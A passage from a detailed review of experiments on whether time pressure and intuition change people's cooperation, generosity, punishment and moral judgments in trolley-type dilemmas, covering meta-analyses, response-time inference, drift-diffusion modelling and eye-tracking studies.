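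Rand also argued that poor compliance and poor understanding of the games had hidden larger effects. If so, experiments with better compliance should show larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues found a small positive relationship between compliance and effect size, but it was not statistically significant, either across all techniques or among the time-pressure studies alone. This test is rough because experiments with good compliance also differ from the others in many ways, but it provides no evidence that stricter enforcement would reveal a large effect.

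Experiments since then have not settled the matter. Capraro counts eleven on cooperation published or in preparation from 2020 on. Five found that promoting intuition increased cooperation, four found no effect and two found a decrease. Both studies that found a decrease compared time pressure with a delay in which people also had to give reasons for their choice, which may do more than give them time to think.

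### Which comparison the averages make

These averages all compare people pushed towards intuition with people pushed towards deliberation, so they can't separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of waiting. If waiting matters more, as Everett and colleagues concluded from their experiment, even the small average effect of time pressure may come mostly from the enforced delay.

Goeschl and Lohse compared time pressure with no time constraint and found less cooperation under pressure. Capraro points out that 43% of people in that experiment broke the time rule, which makes the result hard to rely on. So the best evidence on the effect of hurrying alone consists of a few experiments that disagree, and pooling dozens of comparisons between pressure and delay does not add to that evidence.

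### Who might respond to time pressure

An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions in different people. The earliest proposed explanation for such differences is experience with experiments. Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that only people who had never taken part in laboratory experiments cooperated more when deciding intuitively. In *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments* (2015), Capraro and Cococcioni studied people in India, in a setting where cooperation was rare. Promoting intuition had no effect on newcomers there, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Experienced participants cooperated more than newcomers, but only under time pressure.

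In the earlier research, experience removed the effect of intuition, while in India it seemed to produce one. Capraro and Cococcioni think this supports the hypothesis, because people who arrive without cooperative habits may learn them in the laboratory. That reading is reasonable, but either result provides little support for the hypothesis because it can explain both.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, whose work Capraro describes, looked instead at how much people care about others' earnings. They paid people in the delay group an extra euro if they waited 10 seconds, and took 30 cents from people under pressure for every second they spent on the decision screen. Average cooperation didn't change. Under pressure, people who favour others' interests cooperated more, people who care only about their own earnings behaved no differently, and competitive people cooperated less. If this is right,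 hurrying brings out whatever disposition a person already has, and deliberation makes competitive people more cooperative, which the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't allow for.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on the payoffs. Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle found that it raised cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas where each dollar given up was worth less than two dollars to the other player, and mostly lowered it where each dollar was worth more than four. They suggest that people who deliberate focus more on the total gain. Capraro notes that no existing theory would explain this pattern if it holds up.

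Kvarven and colleagues found little variation between experiments without the emotion instructions, but this doesn't rule out such differences between people. If every sample contains a similar mix of generous and competitive participants, opposite reactions will cancel out to about the same extent in each experiment. But researchers have proposed that responses depend on experience, trust, social values, payoffs, attitudes to risk and age, often based on one or two experiments. Anyone who divides participants in enough ways will find some group that appears to respond. Researchers have tested the proposed effect of gender on giving more rigorously.

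### Giving to strangers and charities

*Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 60 experiments in which 12,574 people in 12 countries played a dictator game or decided whether to donate to a charity, always with real money. It measured each effect in standard deviations of giving, with positive values meaning that people gave more when the experiment promoted intuition.

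The overall effect was −0.015, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. For the 27 time-pressure experiments it was −0.034 (p = 0.349), and none of the other techniques had a detectable effect either. If people's gifts typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average, the overall effect is less than half a percentage point.

Thirteen of the 60 experiments gave a statistically significant result on their own, eight towards selfishness and five towards generosity. Chance alone would produce about three. Either the effect really varies, or researchers tended to report analyses that gave significant results. Fromell and colleagues think false positives in opposite directions are the more likely explanation, and their check on gender supports this.

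Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) argued in *Social heuristics and social roles* that women, but not men, give by habit, because other people expect women to be altruistic and punish them when they are not. In a meta-analysis of 22 dictator-game experiments, 13 of them new, they found that promoting intuition increased giving among women but not among men. Fromell and colleagues repeated the test with 50 experiments, dropping four of the original 22 because those had deceived participants and adding 32 others.

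| Experiments | Effect among women | Effect among men |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, without deception | 0.135 (p = 0.003) | −0.078 (p = 0.087) |
| Added experiments | −0.070 (p = 0.139) | −0.066 (p = 0.063) |
| All 50 | −0.008 (p = 0.843) | −0.079 (p = 0.002) |

The original result appears again in the original data but not in the added experiments, where women and men responded almost identically. Across all 50 experiments, the difference between the sexes is not statistically significant. Men gave slightly less when the experiments promoted intuition, but Fromell and colleagues warn that this, too, could be a false positive.

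Fromell and colleagues also tested the size of the stakes, the country, the type of participant and whether the recipient was a charity, and none of these explained the differences between experiments. Who held the money at the start may have mattered. In eight experiments the money began with the other person and the participant could take it. Intuition seemed to favour generosity more in these experiments than in the usual game, perhaps because leaving the money alone is the first option that comes to mind. The difference was significant in a comparison across all studies (p = 0.005), but not after allowing for other differences between the studies (p = 0.074).

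Finally, they ran an experiment that would work even if some people are impulsively generous and others impulsively selfish. Both kinds of people should have to restrain an impulse when generosity costs them money, which should leave them with less self-control afterwards. One group of dictators made 16 such choices, for example between £8 for each player and £12 for themselves with nothing for the other. A second group chose between the same amounts, rearranged so that one option was better for both players. Everyone then took a five-minute test of self-control, naming the colour of words that spelled the name of a different colour. The researchers found no evidence that the first group's choices had reduced their self-control. The experiment depends on self-control running down with use, which is disputed, so it adds only a little to the pooled results.

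### Punishment and the self-preservation account

The pooled evidence for an effect of intuition is stronger for punishment. In the 2024 version of his review, Capraro combined 38 experimental comparisons in which people could pay to punish someone, mostly by rejecting a low offer in an ultimatum game. Promoting intuition increased punishment by 0.215 standard deviations (0.107 to 0.324). The effect was 0.328 (0.132 to 0.523) for time rules alone, while cognitive load had no detectable effect.

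This is the clearest average effect of a time rule in his review, but it has weaknesses. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means that small studies finding no effect went unpublished, although a standard correction found no missing studies to add. Capraro did not preregister the analysis. His range for the true effect in a new experiment is −0.33 to 0.76, so a reversal would not be surprising. Several of the time studies compared an enforced delay with free response and found that waiting made people accept more low offers. Hochman and colleagues compared time pressure with free response and found fewer rejections under pressure. The average may therefore reflect people calming down while they wait, and does not establish that hurrying makes them more punitive.

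Proposers who could expect punishment also behaved a little more generously when the experiment promoted intuition (0.195, interval 0.019 to 0.371). Promoting intuition had no detectable effect on how much people returned in trust games (−0.049) or how much they sent in the hope of a return (−0.108).

Capraro proposes that intuition favours rules of thumb connected with self-preservation: avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially when that might put oneself at risk, and avoid ending up with less than someone else. Rejecting a low offer fits the rule against ending up with less, even though it costs the responder money, and making a safer offer fits the rule against being harmed. The account is also compatible with a separate pooled result on lying, in which intuition increased dishonesty only when no particular person would lose by it. But Capraro developed the account to organize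 known results, so it still needs experiments designed to test it. The claim about harming others already faces a difficulty, since Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, found no significant pooled effect on sacrificial dilemmas.

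## What a time limit changes inside a decision

The pooled experiments show how much a time limit changes choices on average, but they don't show why. Someone who answers in five seconds may be following an intuition, but she may also have found the choice easy or answered carelessly before taking in the payoffs. Researchers have to rule out ease and carelessness to learn about intuition from quick answers, and the early research on cooperation mostly did not.

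### Why quick answers need not be intuitive

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) took the larger contributions of people who decided quickly as a sign that generosity is intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object that a quick choice need not be intuitive, even if intuitive choices are quick, because people also decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. They take longer over two options they like about equally, whichever one they pick.

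The available options can therefore determine which kind of choice looks quick. If generosity costs participants a lot, many will find it easy to be selfish and few will find it easy to be generous, so selfish choices will be quicker on average. If generosity costs little, the same people may make generous choices more quickly.

Krajbich and colleagues first showed this in a dictator game, where 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds (p = 0.04). People chose the selfish split 64% of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the faster their selfish choices were compared with their generous ones. The researchers then estimated from each person's choices how strongly that person preferred the option they picked. Among choices with equally strong preferences, selfish and generous ones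 did not differ in speed, so the overall difference doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive.

The researchers also had 175 students play three versions of the public goods game, which differed in how much each group member received for every unit contributed.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Quicker half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
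| 0.5 (as in the 2012 experiments) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The quicker half gave more than the slower half only when contributing was cheap. In the version with the original payoffs, they gave somewhat less, although that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If quick answers revealed a cooperative intuition, the quicker half should have given more in every version. Krajbich and colleagues point out that these results come from people who chose their own speed, so they aren't direct evidence about experiments that impose a time limit.

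Rand himself came to a similar view of self-chosen speed. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) found that people who give an intermediate amount take longer than people who give everything or nothing, which they attribute to feeling torn. In *Cooperation and decision time*, Evans and Rand (2018) show the same pattern in data from 1,454 people who played one-off games. This pattern explains why quick people cooperated more in some studies and less in others. Quick decisions are mostly generous where many people give everything and mostly selfish where many give nothing. In two further experiments, Evans and colleagues found that promoting intuition raised cooperation but made people neither less torn nor more extreme in their choices, which suggests that deciding intuitively is different from deciding without conflict.

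Knowing how torn people feel doesn't tell us their first impulse either. Kieslich and Hilbig tracked people's mouse movements in social dilemmas, saw more signs of conflict among those who defected, and inferred that cooperation is the default. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015) reply in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option* that this analysis can't separate impulsive choices from controlled ones. A defector who feels torn may have resisted an impulse to share, or may have reluctantly given in to an impulse to keep the money.

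How quickly someone cooperates also depends on her social value orientation, a measure of how much weight she gives to other people's payoffs compared with her own. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* (Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies with 5,232 people. People who took longer to decide cooperated more if they cared mainly about their own payoff, and less if they cared about others. Response times mainly indicate how strongly people prefer what they choose, which is why some AI researchers use them when training reward models.

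### Mistakes that look generous

A time limit avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter decides who has to answer quickly. But people in a hurry may make more mistakes. In the standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so a selfish player who misreads the rules can only err by giving something, and that mistake looks the same as a deliberate gift.

In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) changed the payoffs so that they could recognise mistakes. Each player had $10. A player earned most by contributing $3 in the "Low" version and $7 in the "High" version. In both versions the group earned most when everyone contributed $9. Giving less than $3 in the Low version, or less than $7 in the High version, reduced the player's own earnings and everyone else's, so neither a selfish player nor a generous one had a reason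 to do it.

At first, 160 students played at their own pace. The slower half responded to the payoffs, giving $4.56 on average in the Low version and $7.05 in the High version. The quicker half gave about the same in both, $5.54 and $6.08. A researcher would have concluded that quick people are more generous after running only the Low version, and less generous after running only the High version. The quicker half also made 73% of the clear mistakes.

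To control decision speed, Recalde and colleagues then gave 80 students a 35-second limit and made another 80 wait 35 seconds before deciding. Anyone who missed the limit earned nothing, but only five missed it. In this test, the payoffs also made contributing the full $10 a mistake.

| Average contribution | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| 35-second limit | $5.85 | $5.55 |
| 35-second wait | $5.43 | $7.38 |

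Students under time pressure again gave about the same amount whatever the payoffs were, and they made about two thirds of the mistakes. When people in all these experiments then played ten more rounds without a time limit, the share of mistaken choices fell from 30% to 9%. This suggests that many of the first contributions came from confusion rather than generosity.

Carelessness probably matters less in simpler games. The students had to find their best choice in a table of payoffs, which is harder than following the usual rule that the experimenter doubles the pot. In Rand and Kraft-Todd's experiment, a 10-second limit made no detectable difference to how much people gave when giving everything paid best. But many people misunderstand even the usual rules, so mistakes could account for some of the small rise in contributions reported in some time-pressure experiments.

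Random mistakes can't explain every effect of hurrying. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a public goods game with identical payoffs. In one, players held 10 tokens each and could contribute them. In the other, the tokens were already in the pot and each player could withdraw up to 10. A 10-second limit had no detectable effect in either version. With a 5-second limit, contributions in the first version did not change, but players in the withdrawal version left about 6 percentage points less in the pot than those who had to wait.

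People in both versions left, on average, more than half of the tokens in the pot. If hurrying had merely led some of them to pick amounts at random, both averages should have fallen towards half. Isler and colleagues propose instead that people feel a selfish impulse to take money that is already there, and that time helps them resist it. They found no clear evidence that time pressure added random errors, or that quick decisions were more extreme, which the conflict-based account predicts. The impulse to take is still far from established, because their result conflicts with a hint in Fromell and colleagues' pooled giving experiments that intuition favours generosity when people can take someone else's money.

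### A model of a single decision

Psychologists first developed the drift-diffusion model to study memory and perception. It gives a precise way to distinguish a leaning toward one option from carelessness. The model treats a decision between two options as a running total of evidence. Each piece of evidence moves the total up or down a little, partly at random. The person chooses one option when the total reaches an upper boundary and the other when it falls to a lower one.

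For a decision about giving, the upper boundary, *a*, can stand for the generous choice and the lower boundary, 0, for the selfish one. The total starts at *z*. A start halfway between the boundaries is neutral, and a start closer to *a* means that the person leans towards generosity before she has weighed the payoffs. This is the closest thing in the model to a generous intuition. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the evidence moves the total. It is positive if she prefers the generous option once she weighs the payoffs, and negative if she prefers the selfish one. With the random part of the movement set to a standard size of 1, the probability of a generous choice is

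*P* = (1 − exp(−2*vz*)) / (1 − exp(−2*va*)).

From a neutral start, the average time to reach a boundary is

*T* = (*a* / 2*v*) × tanh(*va* / 2).

The average decision time *T* is the same for a drift of *v* and −*v*, so a strong preference produces quick decisions whether it is generous or selfish. With *a* = 2, for example, *T* is 0.92 units for a drift of 0.5 in either direction and 0.48 units for a drift of 2.

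Time pressure lowers *a* because someone in a hurry settles for less evidence. Reducing *a* from 2 to 1, with a drift of 0.5 in either direction, cuts the average time from 0.92 to 0.24 units. It also gives random movements more influence over which boundary the total reaches first. The table shows the effect on four people who differ in their preferences and starting points.

| Preference (*v*) | Starting point | Generous choices, no hurry (*a* = 2) | Generous choices, under pressure (*a* = 1) |
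|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (−0.5) | Neutral | 27% | 38% |
| Selfish (−0.5) | 0.7 of the way to generous | 48% | 59% |
| Generous (+0.5) | Neutral | 73% | 62% |
| Generous (+0.5) | 0.7 of the way to generous | 87% | 80% |

The first person has no generous intuition, yet hurrying makes her choose generously 11 percentage points more often. She prefers the selfish option, but when she decides on less evidence, she more often chooses the generous one by mistake. The second person leans towards generosity, and her generous choices also rise by 11 points, so an experimenter who saw only the rise could not tell the two people apart.

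In the model, time pressure moves choices towards the level set by the starting point. With a neutral start that level is 50%, so hurrying adds noise and brings a person's choices closer to an even split without carrying them past it. With a start 0.7 of the way to the generous boundary, the level is 70%. A change that carries someone past 50%, as with the second person, therefore indicates a biased starting point. A leaning towards generosity doesn't guarantee more generosity under pressure. The fourth person's considered preference is even more generous than her leaning, so she becomes less generous when hurrying weakens that preference's influence.

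Opposite changes can also cancel out. If half of a group resembles the first person and half resembles the third, the group chooses generously 50% of the time with or without time pressure, even though pressure shifts each member by 11 points. If 70% resemble the first person and the rest resemble the third, pressure raises the group's average from 41% to 45%. Noise alone produces this rise, which is larger than most of the pooled estimates for cooperation.

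Noise probably didn't produce the positive results in public goods games, though. Contributions there usually average more than half of the money, so random choices would tend to lower the average and could hide part of a cooperative bias.

### People who lean one way in advance

Researchers can look for such leanings by having the same people make many choices at different speeds. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, gave 102 people 200 small dictator games each. In one game, people could choose 95 for themselves and 18 for the other person, or 85 for themselves and 21 for the other person. They had to answer within 2 seconds in one block of games and after at least 10 seconds in another, with no time rule in the other two.

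People who were generous without a time rule became more generous under the 2-second limit (p = 0.024), and people who were selfish became more selfish (p = 0.041). After a wait, the selfish people became less selfish (p = 0.004), while the generous people became only slightly less generous, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.167). If hurrying had only added noise, both groups should have moved towards the middle under pressure. Even under the 2-second limit, people decided faster when they had a stronger preference. This suggests they were still weighing the payoffs and had not switched to an automatic response.

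Chen and Krajbich explain the pattern by each person's starting point, which already leans towards what that person usually chooses. They estimated the starting points from choices made without a time rule and compared them with how the same people had responded to the limit and the wait. Of the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than after the wait, 40 had a starting point closer to the selfish boundary. Of the 46 who were more generous under pressure, 30 had one closer to the generous boundary. The leanings were modest, as people in each group started on average about 55% of the way from the opposite boundary to the one they favoured.

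The explanation depends on an assumption about how hurrying affects a person's leaning. In the last row of the table above, the generous person starts 0.7 of the way to the generous boundary at both speeds, and pressure makes her less generous. If instead her head start over the midpoint stays at 0.4 units while the boundaries move closer together, she starts 0.9 of the way there under pressure, and her generous choices rise from 87% to 94%. Chen and Krajbich assumed something of this second kind in their simulations. They couldn't check it by fitting the model to the hurried choices, because a time limit distorts the distribution of response times that the fitting relies on. So there is reasonably good evidence that people lean in different directions, but only indirect evidence that pressure magnifies these leanings in the way they describe.

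### What people look at first

A person in a hurry may also leave some of the information unread. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* that this explains the effects of time pressure on giving better than either intuition or a biased starting point. People read the payoffs one at a time, starting with the one that matters most to them. With enough time the order makes little difference, but under a tight limit they may decide before properly weighing the second payoff.

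In the main experiment, 60 people accepted or rejected proposals that would give one player more than $50 and the other less. If they rejected a proposal, both players received $50. People had either 1.5 or 10 seconds for each choice, and a camera recorded where they looked. They chose generously 36.5% of the time under the short limit and 41.1% under the long one. This difference was statistically significant, but it did not appear in either of two repetitions with 65 and 49 people, so it is weak evidence about whether people in general are selfish on impulse.

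Under the short limit, people as a group looked more at their own payoff during the first 0.3 seconds, while under the long limit they showed no clear preference. People also differed more in what they looked at first when they had to hurry, and those who cared more about the other person's payoff were less likely to look at their own first.

Teoh and colleagues then compared two versions of the drift-diffusion model, one that accounted for where each person was looking and one with Chen and Krajbich's biased starting points. They fitted both to half of the choices and used them to predict how much each person's generosity changed under pressure in the other half. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.48 for the version with eye movements and at 0.22 for the other, which was not significantly different from zero. The analysis included only 50 people, so this advantage is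 only suggestive. Simulations gave another reason for caution about biased starting points, because the effect of looking at one payoff first can appear as a biased starting point in a model that ignores attention.

The two groups also disagree about who changes under pressure. Teoh and colleagues found no link between how generous people were with 10 seconds and how pressure changed their choices, whereas Chen and Krajbich found that time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. The experiments differ in two ways that might matter. Chen and Krajbich's comparison had no time rule, while Teoh and colleagues sometimes reminded people to take their time if they answered within 2 seconds. Chen and Krajbich also measured generosity by fitting a formula to each person's choices, while Teoh and colleagues counted generous choices.

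The best evidence for the role of attention comes from a second experiment, in which Teoh and colleagues controlled what people saw first. They hid both payoffs, and 200 people recruited online had to click to reveal each one. In some rounds people could choose which payoff to reveal first, and in others they had to begin with a particular one. Under time pressure, people chose less generously when they had to begin with their own payoff than when they had to begin with the other person's. With more time, the order had no detectable effect. Since the researchers set the order, a person's existing preferences can't explain the difference. However, they excluded another 196 participants, almost half of those they recruited, under rules they had fixed in advance.

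A finding about patience also fits this account. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports that Lindner and Rose found people less biased towards immediate rewards under time pressure. A dual-process model would predict more impulsive choices. Lindner and Rose attribute the result to attention, because people in a hurry looked more at the size of the payments and less at their timing.

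Attention may also explain why hurrying affects giving and cooperation differently. *The Games We Play* (2022) reports two preregistered studies with 304 adults in the United States and Canada. In the dictator game, time pressure made people prioritize information about their own payoff. In the ultimatum game, it made them focus more on the payoff of the other person, who could reject the offer. People under pressure also more often chose without looking at both payoffs, so what they looked at first influenced their choice more. This could help explain why proposers in Capraro's pooled results were a little more generous when experiments promoted intuition, while dictators were not.

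*The Games We Play* did not include a separate test of whether the order of information caused the choices. The clicking experiment did, but only for the dictator game. It is also unclear whether people look at a payoff first because they want to use their time well or out of habit. In Teoh and colleagues' main experiment, each person's own payoff always appeared in the same place, so selfish people could have learned to look there without deciding to.

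## Do quick moral verdicts favour rules over consequences?

Across 68 studies, people pushed towards intuition accepted harming one person to save several about 3 percentage points less often on average, and this difference disappears after a correction for unpublished results. Psychologists have often expected people in a hurry to refuse such harm, because refusing seems to need only a quick emotional reaction, while counting lives takes thought. Two small experiments published in 2011 supported this, but larger ones have not.

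### Greene's model and its prediction

The expectation comes from the dual-process model of Joshua Greene and his colleagues, which explains why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. According to the model, the idea of pushing someone triggers a strong intuitive aversion, which a slower, effortful comparison of the outcomes only occasionally overrides. Diverting the trolley triggers little or no aversion, so the comparison usually decides the verdict.

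Greene separates personal dilemmas from impersonal ones. In a personal dilemma, the act does serious bodily harm to a particular person, and the harm doesn't come from diverting an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal and the switch case is impersonal. Giving a consequentialist answer in a personal dilemma takes time because people have to overcome their first reaction. Such answers should therefore be rarer under a deadline and more common when people have time to think. Time should matter much less in impersonal dilemmas.

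In 2008 Greene and his colleagues tested the model by putting people under cognitive load. Each dilemma appeared on a screen letter by letter above a moving stream of digits, and people under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5 (described in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the model). Among the 82 participants, load slowed consequentialist answers by 0.75 seconds on average and did not slow deontological ones, but people gave consequentialist answers just as often with load as without it (summarized in Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 2016).

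Greene and his colleagues had predicted that cognitive load would make consequentialist answers slower, rarer or both, so they could count the slowdown alone as support. The slowdown does suggest that accepting harm takes some extra effort. But people under load evidently made that effort and reached the same verdicts, so the experiment gives no reason to think that hurried people would judge differently.

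### Two experiments that supported the prediction

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether the proposed act was morally right. Students could read each dilemma for up to 35 seconds before the question appeared. One group then had at most 8 seconds to answer, and the other had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In a second experiment, with 80 students and no time limit or enforced wait, they told one group to answer quickly and intuitively and the other to deliberate for as long as they liked. These groups took 4.5 and 12.1 seconds on average.

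Suter and Hertwig also divided the personal dilemmas by whether the harm was the means of saving other people or a side effect of the rescue. Throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat, for example, is harm used as a means. The table shows how often people rejected the harm.

| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
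| Personal, harm as a means | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal, harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant (p = 0.011 and p = 0.034). Greene's model predicts this pattern, which appeared with two different methods. The pattern also counts against the idea that people in a hurry simply say "no" more often, because they didn't in the side-effect dilemmas. However, the top row is based on three dilemmas and about 35 to 40 people per group. Suter and Hertwig also tested each type of dilemma separately, which doesn't establish that time mattered more for one type than for another.

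It is also unclear whether the deadline or the encouragement to deliberate changed the answers. The researchers had chosen dilemmas that split people roughly evenly in a pilot study without time pressure. In the top row, the quick groups were still split evenly, while the slow groups leaned towards accepting the harm. Encouragement to deliberate may therefore have raised acceptance, and the deadline may have had little effect. The pilot is only a rough guide, because the side-effect dilemmas were chosen in the same way but did not split people evenly in the experiments. Random answers would also produce an even split, so some of the quick students may have been guessing.

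Another 34 people spent the 3 minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They rejected harm as a means in 31% of cases, the same rate as those who had spent the time deliberating. This result doesn't fit the model well, because it shows that effortful reasoning was not necessary for the change. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people can also control their first reaction unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that the emotional reaction fades within 3 minutes, whatever people do in the meantime.

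### Larger samples and other time limits

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,102 people, including students in Sweden and Austria and a sample of American adults. Everyone judged four dilemmas, either within 35 seconds or after waiting at least 35 seconds. In the fumes dilemma, a watchman can redirect poisonous fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat dilemma, an injured person who will die in any case can be thrown overboard to save the rest.

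| People who accepted the harm | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (impersonal) | 66% | 59% | 0.016 |
| Fumes (impersonal) | 59% | 55% | 0.282 |
| Footbridge (personal) | 25% | 15% | < 0.001 |
| Lifeboat (personal) | 46% | 51% | 0.060 |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% | 0.103 |

The overall difference was small, not significant and opposite in direction to what Greene's model predicts. The model predicts that time pressure will clearly reduce acceptance of the harm in both the footbridge and lifeboat cases, because the harm in each is personal and a means of saving the others. Acceptance fell by 5 points in the lifeboat case but rose by 10 in the footbridge case, the model's standard example.

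The 35-second limit covered reading as well as deciding, and Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 27 seconds just to read a dilemma. If Tinghög and colleagues' participants read at a similar speed, those under pressure had about 8 seconds left to decide, the same as the limit in Basel. The wait was the weaker part of the design, because it forced people to think for only a few seconds after reading. Tinghög and colleagues checked their method with a simple gamble and different times. People reasoned worse with a 7-second limit than after a 20-second wait, but this doesn't establish that the 35-second rules changed how people thought about dilemmas.

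A weak contrast could hide a real effect, but it would not reverse one. Guessing doesn't explain the reversal either. About 29% of the people under time pressure would have had to answer at random to raise acceptance in the footbridge case from 15% to 25%. That much guessing would have lowered acceptance in the switch case from 59% to about 56%, but acceptance there rose to 66%.

A separate experiment by the same researchers varied mental effort instead of time. 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas, some after a tiring attention task or while remembering seven digits. Students given these extra tasks accepted harm in 46.0% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the others (p = 0.110). The difference is in the direction Greene predicted, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The only significant drop was in the fumes case, an impersonal dilemma for which the model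 predicts little change.

Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, also report a result that goes against the model. (Many psychologists call consequentialist answers "utilitarian".) If people accept a sacrifice even under extreme time pressure, they must need little reflection to see the value of saving more lives.

*Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues, 2024) compared an 8-second limit with free response to test the effect of hurrying alone. Each of 53 students in Padua considered 60 dilemmas. The limit included time to read the proposed act, which left about 1.5 seconds to decide. The students accepted harm in 22% of the footbridge-like dilemmas with or without the limit. In the trolley-like dilemmas, they accepted it in 71% of cases under the limit and 68% without it. The limit did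 speed up their responses, which took nearly twice as long without it.

The Padua experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues offer two other explanations. The time limit may still have been too long, because other researchers have reported fewer consequentialist answers with limits of 4.4 seconds and even 1 second. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues think the type of question is a more likely explanation. Most studies ask whether an act is acceptable, but theirs asked students what they would do, and time pressure may affect judgments more than choices. If so, the results on moral judgments would not apply to what people do when they have to act quickly.

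### The conflict account

Greene's early evidence included the finding that people took longer to accept harm than to reject it in personal dilemmas, seemingly because they needed time to override a reaction. This argument has the same weakness as the one about quick generosity. People who accept the harm in cases such as the footbridge dilemma are a minority, and they may be slow only because they feel torn.

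Baron and colleagues compared response times in dilemmas where people were equally likely to give either answer. If consequentialist answers need an extra step, they should still be slower in these dilemmas, but Tinghög and colleagues report that the difference in speed disappeared. Baron and Gürçay later pooled 26 datasets and found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people gave.

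Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) offer an alternative account in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*. They propose that people differ in how readily they accept harm for a greater good, and that dilemmas differ in how strong a reason they give for accepting it. People are torn when the reasons are about as strong as they require. When the reasons are much weaker or much stronger than that, people decide easily, whether they reject the harm or accept it.

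Three studies, with 100, 80 and 284 people, tested this. Every dilemma involved killing someone with one's own hands as a means of saving others, but the strength of the justification varied. In the weakest case, pushing a bleeding bystander into a pool would draw sharks away from five people. In other versions, the killing would save 100,000 people, or the victim would die anyway or was about to throw a grenade. People rated how right or wrong the act was on a four-point scale, then rated how much conflict they had felt.

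People approved of killing more often when the reasons for it were stronger, and they reported the most conflict over the cases in between. Those who approved felt more torn than those who disapproved in the shark case, but less torn in the grenade case. Response times, which the researchers measured only in the study with 80 people, showed the same pattern, with approval slower than disapproval in the shark case and faster in the grenade case. That reversal is hard to explain with a model in which consequentialist answers always need an extra, slower step.

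Rosas and colleagues also argue that Greene's model can't explain why approval rises with the number of lives saved, because every case involved both a personal killing and a benefit. This objection seems too strict, since someone who compares outcomes carefully will give more weight to 100,000 lives than to five. Their own account doesn't fit all the data either, because people who called an act totally right reported little conflict but did not answer quickly.

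The account gives no general reason for a deadline to favour either answer. The deadline's effect would depend on the person and the dilemma, much as it depends on whether people lean towards generosity or selfishness in the drift-diffusion model. This would explain why the experiments disagree, although a theory that predicts no direction would fit almost any mixture of results. In their largest study, Rosas and colleagues added cognitive load, which made people very slightly less consequentialist (p = 0.029). The group without load included more men, who approved of killing more often, and the effect was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this (p = 0.054).

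### The pooled evidence

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 papers in which interfering with or encouraging deliberation had the effect Greene predicted and 10 in which it did not. This count ignores how large and precise each result was. Rehren took both into account in a meta-analysis of 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used time rules, cognitive load, depletion or induction, and all asked for a moral judgment rather than a choice of action.

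Rehren measured effects in standard deviations (*g*), where positive values mean that deliberation favoured consequentialist answers. The average effect was 0.06 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). In a dilemma that splits people evenly, that is a shift of about 3 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that Suter and Hertwig reported for their 8-second limit. An experiment would need about 8,700 people to detect an effect this small reliably, and the average study had 195.

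Of the 109 separate results, 33 came from studies that used time pressure or enforced delay, and their pooled effect did not differ significantly from zero. Neither did the pooled effects for cognitive load, depletion or induction. Studies that combined several techniques, which should have influenced people's thinking most, had an average effect of −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.00), slightly against the prediction.

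The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so on its own it is compatible with a small effect in the direction Greene predicts. The stronger reason for doubt is that small studies with results against the model are almost entirely missing from the published literature. Rehren used two methods to estimate the average without this gap. Trim-and-fill adds the studies that seem to be missing, 17 here, and gives −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). PET-PEESE, which uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results, gives −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02). Rehren warns that PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, so its negative figure is better read as a sign of no effect than as evidence that deliberation makes people less consequentialist.

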